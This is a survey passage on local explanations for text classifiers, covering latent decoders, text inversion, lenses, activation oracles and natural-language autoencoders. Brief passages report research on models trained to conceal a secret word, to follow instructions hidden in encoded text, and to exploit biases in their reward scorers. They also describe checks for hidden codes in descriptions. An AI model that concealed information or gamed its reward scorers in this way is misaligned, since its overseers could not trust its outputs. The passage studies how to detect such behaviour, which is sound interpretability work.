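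Learned directions are another option. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim computed each one as the average difference between activations for at least 30 matched pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They tested whether the model responded more readily to these directions than to mixtures of two of them. They measured this with an exponent $p$, which is 2 if the model responds equally readily to both and larger if it responds less readily to mixtures. The median was 2.30 for the learned directions and about 2 for random directions and for principal components, the directions in which activations vary most.

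The effect was consistent across the six models but small. With $p = 2.30$, an even mixture has to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p} \approx 1.05$ times as large as a pure direction to have the same effect, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each direction. Learned directions are still attractive because each has a meaning and a few dozen of them can replace thousands of coordinates. But the user has to choose the concepts in advance, so an explanation can miss a word that matters for a reason those concepts don't cover.

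### Activations outside the normal range

Altered activations often differ measurably from real ones. Grant and colleagues tested three common ways of altering activations in Llama models, which were adding an average difference, rebuilding the vector with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping parts of two vectors. In each case, the altered activations were further from the real ones than a comparable set of real activations was. These results measure distance, not the share of activations that leave the normal range. That share would depend on where one draws the boundary.

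Leaving the range can be harmless. For example, a change along one of the 767 directions that a two-class output layer ignores does not affect the decision. But Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which leaving the range gives a misleading result. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to the class B vector (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network assigns this vector to class A through a ReLU unit that is inactive for every real vector of either class. An experimenter would see the expected switch and wrongly conclude that the network normally tells the classes apart this way.

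Language models can partly correct unusual activations. Finlayson and colleagues found that synthetic activations behaved more like real ones with each additional layer. A moderate change can instead move an activation into another region of normal activity. When the researchers added the average difference between Chinese and English activations to English text in Llama 3.1, the model's next token was Chinese 59% of the time and clearly not Chinese 17% of the time. Tuning the strength of the added difference once for all texts raised the Chinese share to 68.1%, and choosing a strength for each activation raised it to 69.1%. On text from another source, the shares were 74.8% and 77.9%, so the best strength depends somewhat on the text.

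Large changes to a model's activations damage its output. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 when researchers added vectors to the activations to change the model's behaviour, compared with about 88 when they used prompts. Luo and colleagues note that such vectors often have to be as long as the activation, and adding one that long rotates the activation by 45 degrees if the two are perpendicular. In one of their examples, the model kept repeating the same phrase.

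To reduce the damage, Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on a billion activations. They added noise to each altered activation and used the model to remove it, which moved the activation back towards the normal range. The resulting text was more fluent than without this step when the intended effect was equally strong. LioNets could use a similar step before decoding, though it might undo part of the change the explanation is meant to test.

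The diffusion model handles one position at a time, so it cannot check a whole grid. Suppose we take the grid for a text about a loan and replace the vector at "bank" with the one from a text about a river. Each vector in the new grid comes from a real text, but there may be no single text that produces them all.

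## What would a useful decoder back to text have to do?

LioNets needs a text for every altered vector, but in a transformer there may be no text that produces the altered activations. The decoded texts must still meet certain requirements for the explanation to be useful. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, say that a text generator must be able to reconstruct the original text and must place similar texts close together. The experiments with LioNets suggest three more requirements: round-trip consistency, fluency and enough variation to show the effect of each word.

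### Five requirements

If the unaltered vector doesn't decode to the original text, the neighbourhood surrounds some other text, and the surrogate explains the prediction for that text instead. Cai and colleagues measured this effect by changing the autoencoder that generates neighbours in XPROAX, their explanation method. They used the explanations to edit the titles of Amazon reviews, masking words that supported the classifier's prediction and adding words that opposed it. If an explanation is good, these edits should sharply reduce the classifier's confidence.

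| Autoencoder | Coordinates | Reconstruction loss | Confidence drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising adversarial (DAAE) | 32 | 11.77 | 0.464 |
| DAAE | 64 | 5.47 | 0.528 |
| DAAE | 96 | 4.18 | 0.557 |
| DAAE | 128 | 3.93 | 0.567 |
| Variational (VAE) | 32 | 25.23 | 0.329 |
| VAE | 64 | 25.72 | 0.268 |
| VAE | 96 | 27.00 | 0.296 |
| VAE | 128 | 27.75 | 0.332 |

The titles average 8.5 words. If the losses are totals per title in natural logarithms, as their size suggests, the largest DAAE gives the correct word a typical probability of 63%, compared with 4% for the largest VAE. For the title "stay the hell away from this book", the DAAE produced neighbours such as "stay the hell away for this book", while the VAE produced "where is jamie lee s a?". The two types of model also arrange texts differently in the latent space, so reconstruction may not explain the whole gap between them.

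Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee round-trip consistency. Reconstruction tests only vectors encoded from texts, whereas the round trip starts from an altered vector. LioNets weights each decoded text by the distance of the vector it was decoded from, regardless of where the text itself would be encoded. *XPROAX* (Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi, 2021) instead encodes each decoded text again and bases its weight on the new distance. This corrects the weights, but it can't supply close neighbours if the decoder produced none.

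Nearby vectors should also decode to similar texts. An autoencoder can rebuild every text perfectly and still put "good food" next to "terrible parking", because its decoder only has to tell them apart. The DAAE discourages this by learning to reconstruct the original texts from damaged copies. If "good food" loses its first word, the remaining "food" could equally have come from "great food", and reconstruction is easier when those two texts have similar vectors.

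A decoder should turn small steps in latent space into small changes in wording, but this can conflict with the reason for using a classifier's own latent space, which is that it places texts close together when the classifier treats them as similar. A sentiment classifier might give "the food was great" and "what a wonderful waiter" nearly the same vector, and put "worth the money" far from "not worth the money". Even an ideal decoder for that space would sometimes turn a small step into a completely different sentence. The resulting texts would share few words, so a linear surrogate over words would have little to learn from.

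Fluency matters because a classifier may treat broken sentences differently from ordinary ones. But a fluent decoder can hide missing information. If the vector no longer encodes what the customer ate, a decoder trained on restaurant reviews can still write "pizza", and the reader can't tell that the word didn't come from the vector.

Finally, the neighbours must vary enough. Every word has to be missing from some of them, and words have to disappear separately. If "very" and "bland" always disappear together and the prediction then falls by 0.4, ridge regression gives each word 0.2, even if "bland" causes the whole drop. Cai and colleagues adapted an image explainer called ABELE to text. It searches the latent space with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. In an extreme case of too little variation, all five of its example texts with the same label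 as "the desserts were very bland" were copies of that sentence.

### Small steps and large steps

Such copies are common because a text can change only by whole tokens, while a vector can move by any amount. Suppose a decoder picks the highest-scoring word at each position, and moving the vector in some direction changes the four words of a text at distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Any step shorter than 1.0 returns the original, and any step longer than 1.3 replaces all four words. Only steps between 1.0 and 1.3 change some words and keep others, and the fourth word never changes without the other three. Many decoders also write one word at a time and use each word to choose the next, so an early change can alter the rest of the sentence.

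Smaller steps don't solve the problem. Cai and colleagues varied the number of points between two vectors from 6 to 14 and found little effect on the explanations. Most of the additional points decoded to texts they already had, which their method discards as duplicates. A decoder could instead draw its words at random, which would give different texts even for the same vector. But this variation would come from the decoder and provide no information about the latent space.

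### Capacity and retention

A vector has more than enough capacity for a short text. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes $\log_2 30{,}000 \approx 14.9$ bits, so twenty tokens take about 297. A vector of 768 sixteen-bit numbers holds 12,288 bits, enough for 826 tokens. Real text needs fewer bits per token because some words are much more likely than others.

In practice, a network cannot use all of this capacity. The smallest DAAE in the table has 32 coordinates, which hold 512 bits at sixteen bits each. A nine-word title needs at most 134 bits with a vocabulary of 30,000, but the model's reconstruction loss was still three times that of the version with 128 coordinates. Noise reduces the usable capacity further. If perturbation leaves only one reliable bit in each of 768 coordinates, the vector can hold about 51 tokens.

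By the same count, at most one in $2^{11{,}991}$ of the possible vectors can come from a text of twenty tokens. Exact round-trip consistency is therefore impossible after almost any random change to a vector, and a decoder can only aim for a text whose vector is close to the altered one.

The vector must also retain enough information to identify the text. A two-class classifier needs only one bit for its decision, so it may give "the waiter was rude" and "the soup was cold" the same vector. No decoder can then tell which sentence the classifier received, however many coordinates the vector has. The decoder can only return the more likely one. An explanation based on that guess might name the waiter when the customer complained about the soup.

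### xSPELLS

One way around this loss is to use a different latent space. *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars* (Lampridis, State and colleagues, 2022) trains a separate VAE to rebuild texts and treats the classifier as a black box. Its method, xSPELLS, encodes the text, draws 600 random vectors and keeps the 200 closest to the original. It decodes these, labels the resulting texts with the classifier and fits a decision tree to the latent coordinates. Since readers can't interpret the coordinates, the explanation consists of up to five decoded texts with the same label as the original, up to five with another label, and the most common words in each group.

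How well a VAE reconstructs texts depends heavily on which texts it was trained on. Lampridis and colleagues measured the distance between originals and reconstructions on a scale where 0 means the same words in the same proportions and 1 means no words in common. When they trained the VAE on the texts they wanted to explain, the average distance was between 0.26 and 0.59 on five datasets. When they kept those texts out of the training data, it was about 0.95 on the two datasets they tried. They also tested Optimus, a VAE pretrained on Wikipedia (unrelated to the attention method of the same name), and got distances between 0.76 and 0.95.

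The argument for Optimus is that it keeps the meaning of a text and changes the words. Some examples support this. For the spam comment "Check out this video on youtube", one neighbour was "check out my black dubstep video". Others do not. For the question "what is money made of", a neighbour was "what is the literal meaning of thank you notes", and for a line about George Orwell from a film review, it was "a charmer from belgium".

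Even so, the decision trees agreed with the classifiers on at least 97% of the neighbours. Like the low fitting error of LioNets, this is weak evidence for the explanations, because Lampridis and colleagues measured agreement on the same neighbourhoods they used to fit the trees. Agreement also tests only whether the tree predicts the labels of the decoded texts, and those texts may have little to do with the original.

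In another test, a simple classifier trained on the decoded examples predicted the label of the original text better than one trained on random texts. Examples from Optimus worked about as well as those from the VAE that had seen the texts. The examples therefore carry some information about the label, even when they share few words with the text they are meant to explain.

### Posterior collapse

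The VAE's poor reconstructions have a well-known cause. A VAE's encoder turns a text $x$ into a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over vectors $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the text from a random draw. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)} \ln p(x|z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second, the KL divergence, grows as the distribution for this text departs from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard normal. It keeps the latent space free of gaps, so that a random vector has a good chance of decoding to a sensible text. But it also penalizes storing information. If storing a detail raises the KL term by 10 and lowers the reconstruction loss by only 8, training removes the detail.

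Text decoders are especially prone to posterior collapse because they write one word at a time and can predict much of a sentence from the words already written. Ignoring the vector entirely may then give the lowest loss. When this happens, the encoder gives every text the same distribution, the KL term falls to zero, and the decoder writes plausible sentences unrelated to the input. Bowman and colleagues described the problem in 2016 and proposed KL annealing, which starts training with almost no weight on the KL term and raises it gradually. Lampridis and colleagues tried annealing on xSPELLS, but the results were not good enough to use.

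Collapse can also affect only part of the vector. In *Variational Autoencoders for Semi-supervised Text Classification* (2016), about 10 of the 50 latent coordinates had a KL value clearly above zero at the end of training. The rest carried almost no information about the text. If LioNets perturbed each coordinate in turn, about four fifths of the changes would have no systematic effect on the decoded text.

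A model can do well on a downstream task even when its latent vector holds little information about the text. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder* (2020) reports that among ordinary VAEs, those that predicted the sentiment of Yelp reviews well had tiny KL values. Sentiment takes one bit, so a nearly empty vector can be enough to predict it. An autoencoder without the KL term rebuilt the reviews almost perfectly, with an edit distance of 0.00. Reconstructing short texts is therefore feasible, but it is hard to combine with a latent space in which one can move around.

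### XPROAX

Cai and colleagues chose the DAAE for XPROAX because it seemed likely to meet both requirements. They trained it on 200,000 short reviews, and it represents each text as 128 numbers. They also replaced random sampling with a search for the decision boundary, the border between texts that the classifier labels differently.

XPROAX begins with real reviews that the classifier labels differently from the text to be explained, and keeps the 25 whose vectors are closest to that text's. It picks two of these at random and decodes points on the line between them. If a point still has the opposite label, XPROAX also decodes points on the line from there to the original text. The closest new texts with the opposite label become the starting points for the next round. Finally, XPROAX fits a linear regression to the words of the closest texts from both classes.

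The new words in these neighbours can be informative, like the counterfactual words of LioNets. A random forest classed "fries are n't worth coming back" as positive, and the strongest new word in the XPROAX explanation was "not", which counted towards the negative class. The forest had apparently learned to handle "not" but ignored "n't". In the 2023 paper, a recurrent classifier labelled the generated sentence "the sausage were very good." as negative. "Sausage" occurred fewer than 20 times in the 20,000 training reviews, but more than four times as often in negative reviews as in positive ones. LIME could not have found this because the text being explained was about desserts.

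### One black box explaining another

*Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2024) criticizes XPROAX, the same group's own method. It argues that a generator is also an opaque network, so XPROAX explains one black box with another that may be more complicated. A generator usually has to learn more than a classifier, since it is easy to turn a language generator into a classifier but not the other way round. The paper also cites the gap in explanation quality between the DAAE and the VAE, which differed only in training method.

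The explanations still have some value despite this objection, because the classifier itself labels the decoded texts, and anyone can read them and check the labels. But readers can't see why the generator produced these texts and not others. If it never produces a sentence with a certain word, the surrogate has no data on that word.

Their alternative, XPROB, edits real texts without a neural network. It takes the 80 most similar reviews with the opposite label, judged by their words, and inserts words from the original one at a time. For each word $w$, it looks for the place that maximises

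$$\frac{P(w \mid \text{word before}) \cdot P(w \mid \text{word after})}{e^{\,j-i}}$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the positions of the words before and after $w$. XPROB estimates the probabilities by counting word pairs in 20,000 reviews. The denominator favours edits that replace few words. Repeating this step produces a series of texts that gradually approach the original. Each edit has a reason that a person can look up, but the results can be clumsy, such as "were the very bland: desserts".

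The table shows the drop in confidence after editing texts according to each explanation, as reported in 2023. In this comparison, xSPELLS and ABELE used the same DAAE as XPROAX.

| Method | Amazon, random forest | Amazon, recurrent network | Yelp, random forest | Yelp, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.204 | 0.343 | 0.370 | 0.506 |
| xSPELLS | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.250 | 0.288 |
| ABELE | 0.235 | 0.281 | 0.458 | 0.448 |
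| XPROAX | 0.503 | 0.567 | 0.751 | 0.827 |
| XPROB | 0.509 | 0.610 | 0.690 | 0.819 |

The low scores for xSPELLS and ABELE show that a good decoder isn't enough if the method searches the latent space badly or explains its results with word counts. XPROB's scores are close to XPROAX's, which suggests that fluency matters less than the other requirements, at least for reviews of about nine words.

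The comparison with LIME is less fair. XPROAX and XPROB can add new words such as "good" to a negative review, while LIME can use only the words of the original review. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. In the 2021 paper, they also tested a baseline that removed up to three random words and inserted one with a strong opposite sentiment. It lowered the confidence by 0.136 to 0.287, far less than XPROAX did. The choice of words therefore matters, but the test doesn't show that XPROAX scores the original words better.

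In a test of stability, XPROAX did worse than LIME. The researchers put 200 adjective-noun pairs into five short sentences each, such as "The soup is bland" and "Very bland soup", and measured how much the adjective's score varied. The average deviation was 0.148 for XPROAX, 0.109 for LIME and 0.082 for XPROB.

The 2024 paper also used BERT as the classifier. XPROAX and XPROB again produced almost equal drops, 0.583 and 0.584 on Amazon and 0.770 and 0.760 on Yelp. XPROAX took about nine seconds per explanation and XPROB one second. Their linear surrogates fitted BERT's predictions better than LIME's, with an $R^2$ on Amazon of 0.878 for XPROAX, 0.828 for XPROB and 0.694 for LIME, though each method fitted its surrogate to different texts.

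These experiments come close to a LioNets for transformers, but they leave out its central idea, which is to find neighbours using the representations of the model being explained. BERT only labels the finished texts. The 128 numbers come from the DAAE, so two texts are neighbours if the DAAE represents them similarly, whether or not BERT does.

### Recovering text from the model's own vectors

A decoder can recover the text from a transformer's activations only if the text is still in them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is for decoder-only models such as GPT, because two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last position. The proof assumes random initial weights, a finite number of ordinary training steps and smooth activation functions such as GELU.

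The proof considers the squared distance between the vectors of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A single choice of weights that gives a nonzero distance rules out the first case. If the prompts differ at an earlier token, weights that make an attention head copy that token to the last position will separate the vectors. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the distance zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a training step cannot shrink a region with volume to a set without any, so the probability remains zero after training. A person could still build a collision on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

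They checked this with billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector. The smallest distances were well above their threshold of $10^{-6}$.

The theorem shows only that the vectors differ, possibly by a tiny amount, so it doesn't contradict the point that classifiers discard information. In exact arithmetic, even a single number could be different for every text, but a sixteen-bit number has at most 65,536 values, and there are more than $10^{89}$ texts of twenty tokens. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that real models use numbers of finite precision, and extends the proof to the probabilities a model assigns to the next token. If even these probabilities identify the prompt in theory, injectivity is little help in choosing a latent space for explanations. For example, if the vectors of two texts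 with the same sentiment differ by 0.0001, noise of 0.1 on each coordinate makes it practically impossible to tell them apart.

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the vectors at every position of one layer. Because the mask hides later tokens, SIPIT can work from left to right. It tries candidate tokens at the first position until one produces the observed vector, keeps that token and moves on. For twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, this takes at most 600,000 trials, and gradients can guide the search to the right token sooner. Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone should be possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also uses the vectors at all positions, and similarly distinguishes the existence of a single correct reconstruction from the difficulty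 of computing it.

### What happens to an altered vector

A method that recovers text exactly meets the requirement of accurate reconstruction, but it may not be able to decode altered vectors, because the inverse exists only for vectors that real texts produce.

Suppose a model has two tokens, A and B, whose vectors at the first position are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If noise moves the vector for A to (0.9, 0.1), neither token matches within a tolerance of 0.01, and SIPIT cannot return an answer. If the algorithm were changed to accept the nearest token, it would return A, and the perturbation would have no effect on the output. At (0.4, 0.6) it would return B. The nearest-token version therefore has the same problem with small and large steps as any other decoder.

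Longer texts add a further difficulty. Suppose the first token changes from A to B, but the vector at the second position stays the same. That vector came from a text beginning with A, while SIPIT now computes its candidates for a text beginning with B. Probably none of them fits, and each time SIPIT has to choose one anyway, the next comparison becomes less reliable. A consistent change would have to alter every later vector as the model would have, which random noise doesn't do. Nikolaou and colleagues designed SIPIT to recover real prompts, so this doesn't undermine their result.

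Vec2text (Morris et al., 2023) is better suited to altered vectors. It reconstructs text from embeddings, the single vectors that search systems use to compare whole texts. A trained model guesses the text, then repeatedly compares the guess's embedding with the target and revises the text. Because it looks for a text whose vector is close to the target, it always returns something, and the remaining distance measures the error. But a classifier's summary vector doesn't have to preserve as much of a text's content as a search embedding does. The method also doesn't ensure that the neighbours vary one word at a time.

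LioNets could use the same check with any decoder. It would run each decoded text through the transformer being explained, measure the distance to the original vector at the chosen layer, and use this distance to set the text's weight. Texts too far from the original vector would get little weight or be dropped.

If every text has to go through the transformer again anyway, the decoder may be unnecessary. ALIME, an earlier method for tabular data, generates neighbours in the input space and uses an autoencoder only to measure how close they are. For a transformer, one could generate texts by editing, as XPROB does, and weight them by their distance in the transformer's own latent space. Every vector would then come from a real text, so text and vector would match exactly, and the edits could include single-word changes. However, the latent space would no longer be a source of new texts. The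 method would find a review with very different wording but nearly the same vector only if the editing happened to produce it.

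## Can an explanation stop at internal features instead of decoding to text?

If no decoder can turn an altered vector into a suitable text, an explanation could describe the vector itself. Researchers have tried reading it as a list of words, training a language model to describe it, and splitting it into features that each get a score. These methods don't have to rebuild an input, but they answer different questions than LioNets does.

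### Reading a vector as words

The logit lens multiplies a vector from an earlier layer by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as the model does in its output step, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) notes that this works reasonably well in late layers but worse in earlier ones, where the model may represent the same concept along other directions. The tuned lens adds a linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to that output and miss the intermediate steps of a calculation.

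They propose the Jacobian lens instead. It measures how a small change to the vector at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ would affect the final vectors at that position and all later ones, on average over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

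Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Suppose the first coordinate of the final vector is the score for "cat", the second is the score for "dog", and the layers after $\ell$ swap the two coordinates on average. For the vector (3, 1) at layer $\ell$, the logit lens ranks "cat" first and the Jacobian lens ranks "dog" first.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. None of the calculation appeared in the output, but partway through the word "crookedly", the top words in the lens went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers, before changing to the next piece of "crookedly".

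The lens covers only a small part of the vector. Combinations of a few of its word directions, typically 25 at most, never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. That part still had most of the influence on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped the item's vector for another's. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the part that the lens can express, and in 5% when they swapped only the rest, with the change scaled to the same size. Some advantage for the lens's part is unsurprising, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output words.

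A model can also use information that the lens doesn't reveal. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage set in the past, it chose a suitable word, but "past" never appeared among the top words in the lens. "Past" did appear when the researchers asked the model when the events took place. The lens therefore shows what the model is disposed to say, which may leave out information that determined its prediction. It also doesn't show which input words caused a concept to appear.

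Each direction in the lens belongs to a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores whole phrases by deriving a direction from each phrase and comparing it with the vector. The candidate phrases come partly from the source text, so a phrase could appear in the results because of that text rather than the vector. To check for this, the method keeps the candidates fixed, swaps in a different vector and tests whether the ranking changes.

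Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) can produce longer answers. It inserts the vector into a new prompt and lets the model continue, without further training. But the new prompt also influences the answer, and the model was never trained to process a middle-layer vector there.

### Training a model to answer questions about a vector

LatentQA (Pan et al., 2024) adds the missing training. It trains a language model to answer questions about activations from conversations whose instructions are known, such as one in which the assistant has to talk like a pirate. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) adds yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets and the task of predicting the 1 to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Its training set has about a million examples.

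An activation oracle receives a question in ordinary text, together with one or more vectors. Each vector $v$ enters at a placeholder token, where the oracle adds it to its own activation $h$ after the second layer:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$, so activations from different layers arrive at a consistent size.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with hidden information. Some of these models generated hints about a secret word but never the word itself. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the models followed instructions hidden in encoded text, and the oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

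An oracle might succeed by recovering the nearby text from the vector and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as a confound that makes oracles hard to evaluate. Such an oracle would amount to a latent decoder plus a step that answers questions from the decoded text, and its answers would contain no information beyond what is in that text.

Karvonen and colleagues controlled for this by asking about facts absent from the text. They trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, gave them only the sentence "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy on three open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles therefore recovered some information that the text didn't contain. But most of their answers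 were wrong, even though the fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly. Some of the details may not have been in the activations.

The oracles also gave wrong answers without any sign of doubt, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. A question can suggest an answer too. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can answer yes without finding that information in the vector.

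### Checking a description by rebuilding the vector

Natural-language autoencoders avoid leading questions and have a built-in check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbalizer, turns a vector $h$ into a short text $z$. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Both learn to reduce the squared error

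$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, trying several descriptions and favouring the ones that lead to smaller errors.

This objective does not require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting point. Reconstruction explained 30% to 40% of the variance after the first stage and 60% to 80% at the end. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average vector.

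This resembles round-trip consistency, which requires the network being explained to produce nearly the same vector when it reads the decoded text. Here, though, a specially trained reconstructor reads a description and predicts the vector. The network itself might produce a completely different vector from the description, so the description can't serve as a neighbour in LioNets.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the vector. The description can still be false. If the verbalizer wrote "a text about Tuesday" for every cake recipe and nothing else, the reconstructor would learn to produce the vector for cake recipes from this phrase, with little error.

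Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information is unlikely to depend on exact wording. But these tests wouldn't detect a code like the one in the Tuesday example, because a French translation would still mention Tuesday.

The first stage of training makes such a code less likely, but real descriptions do contain invented details. For example, the verbalizer's description of a text on Korean historical records included a chronicle that the text didn't mention, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text, which stayed roughly flat during training even though reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than names or quotations, as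 were claims that recurred at neighbouring positions compared with those that appeared only once.

They also deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for single texts were noisy. Among false claims, deleting those related to the topic worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. For example, a claim that names the wrong chronicle still indicates that the text concerns Korean history, so it can improve the reconstruction.

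We can check these claims against the text, but we have no such check for claims about what the model was computing. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a recipe. The description is probably wrong about the computation, but we can't rule out that the model represented something to do with dogs.

Interventions provide a separate test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. Replacing the activation with the vector reconstructed from the edited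 description had no effect.

In a second experiment, the model had to choose an odd number, although its instructions included a formula rewarding even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the added vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a new instruction. The experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but the activation could represent a belief, the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

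### Can a description explain what an input changed?

A local explanation should tell us whether the output would change if part of the input were different. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested something close to this on Qwen3-8B. The researchers gave the model 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark next to the right answer, followed by one with the mark next to a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then decided, from a description of the activation at the mark, whether the mark had influenced the model.

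Accuracy on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps. Bazzani and Mossing also tried supplying activations from 28 layers and a weighted combination of earlier positions, which improved results on most other tests but not on this one. They suspect that the activations contain little information about what would have happened with another input. They also cite a 2026 study in which several methods for reading activations, including these autoencoders, did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

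This seriously limits local explanations. A vector records the state that one input produced. The effect of a different input depends on the vector that input would produce, which a description of the first vector does not directly reveal. LIME and LioNets at least run the network on altered inputs.

Descriptions of activations can still reveal information that is hard to get from the text. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing a writer's age group or native language, or a book's period, from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone. Under the definitions in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), someone who reads activations can outperform an ideal reader of the transcript only on information that is absent from the input. Qwen's results are consistent with this if the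 ideal reader is much better than Qwen.

Better training can reduce the number of invented details. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, and the share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Descriptions of how the model solved mathematics problems also became less informative after the early training steps, even as reconstruction kept improving.

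### Scoring neurons and clusters

Attribution can also stop at the network's internal units. A backward method such as AttnLRP already scores the neurons in every layer on its way to the input, so these scores require no extra computation. Achtibat and colleagues used them to find neurons relevant to a prediction, and changed the predicted word from "Arctic" to "Desert" by manipulating neurons. Such manipulation tests the neurons' effect directly, without altering the text. However, one example doesn't show how often neurons with high relevance have such an effect.

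Single neurons are also hard to name, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Latent concept attribution (LACOAT), which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead clusters the vectors that a layer produces for words in the training texts. To explain a prediction, it finds the important words in the input and assigns each word's vector to a cluster. If "cold" falls into a cluster with "rude" and "unfriendly", the reader learns that the model represented it as describing a person rather than soup. LACOAT still needs an attribution method to choose the important words.

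### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder splits a vector into many directions, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $a_i$ is its activation, which is usually zero, and $b$ is a constant. An explanation can assign scores to the features. A LioNets-style surrogate could do this by changing the activations $a_i$, running the remaining layers and fitting a linear model to the results. It wouldn't need a text decoder, but the altered vectors could still be unlike any that real texts produce.

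As Šekrst and Geld point out, training rewards only a good reconstruction from few active features, whether or not people can interpret them. Someone has to name each feature afterwards by looking at texts where it is most active, and the name may describe something that merely accompanies what the feature responds to. For example, if angry customers write most of the refund requests in a collection, a feature for anger might be named "refunds".

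The feature that would explain a behaviour may also be missing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Their sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the concept that connected the model's odd habits, which was the idea of such biases.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attribution finds the features that affect a model. They trained a linear probe (a small separate classifier) to recognise positive and negative film reviews from SST-2, using the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They trained a second probe, with one hidden layer, on the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active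 in at least 5% of reviews. They then used SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, to score the features' contributions to each probe's output.

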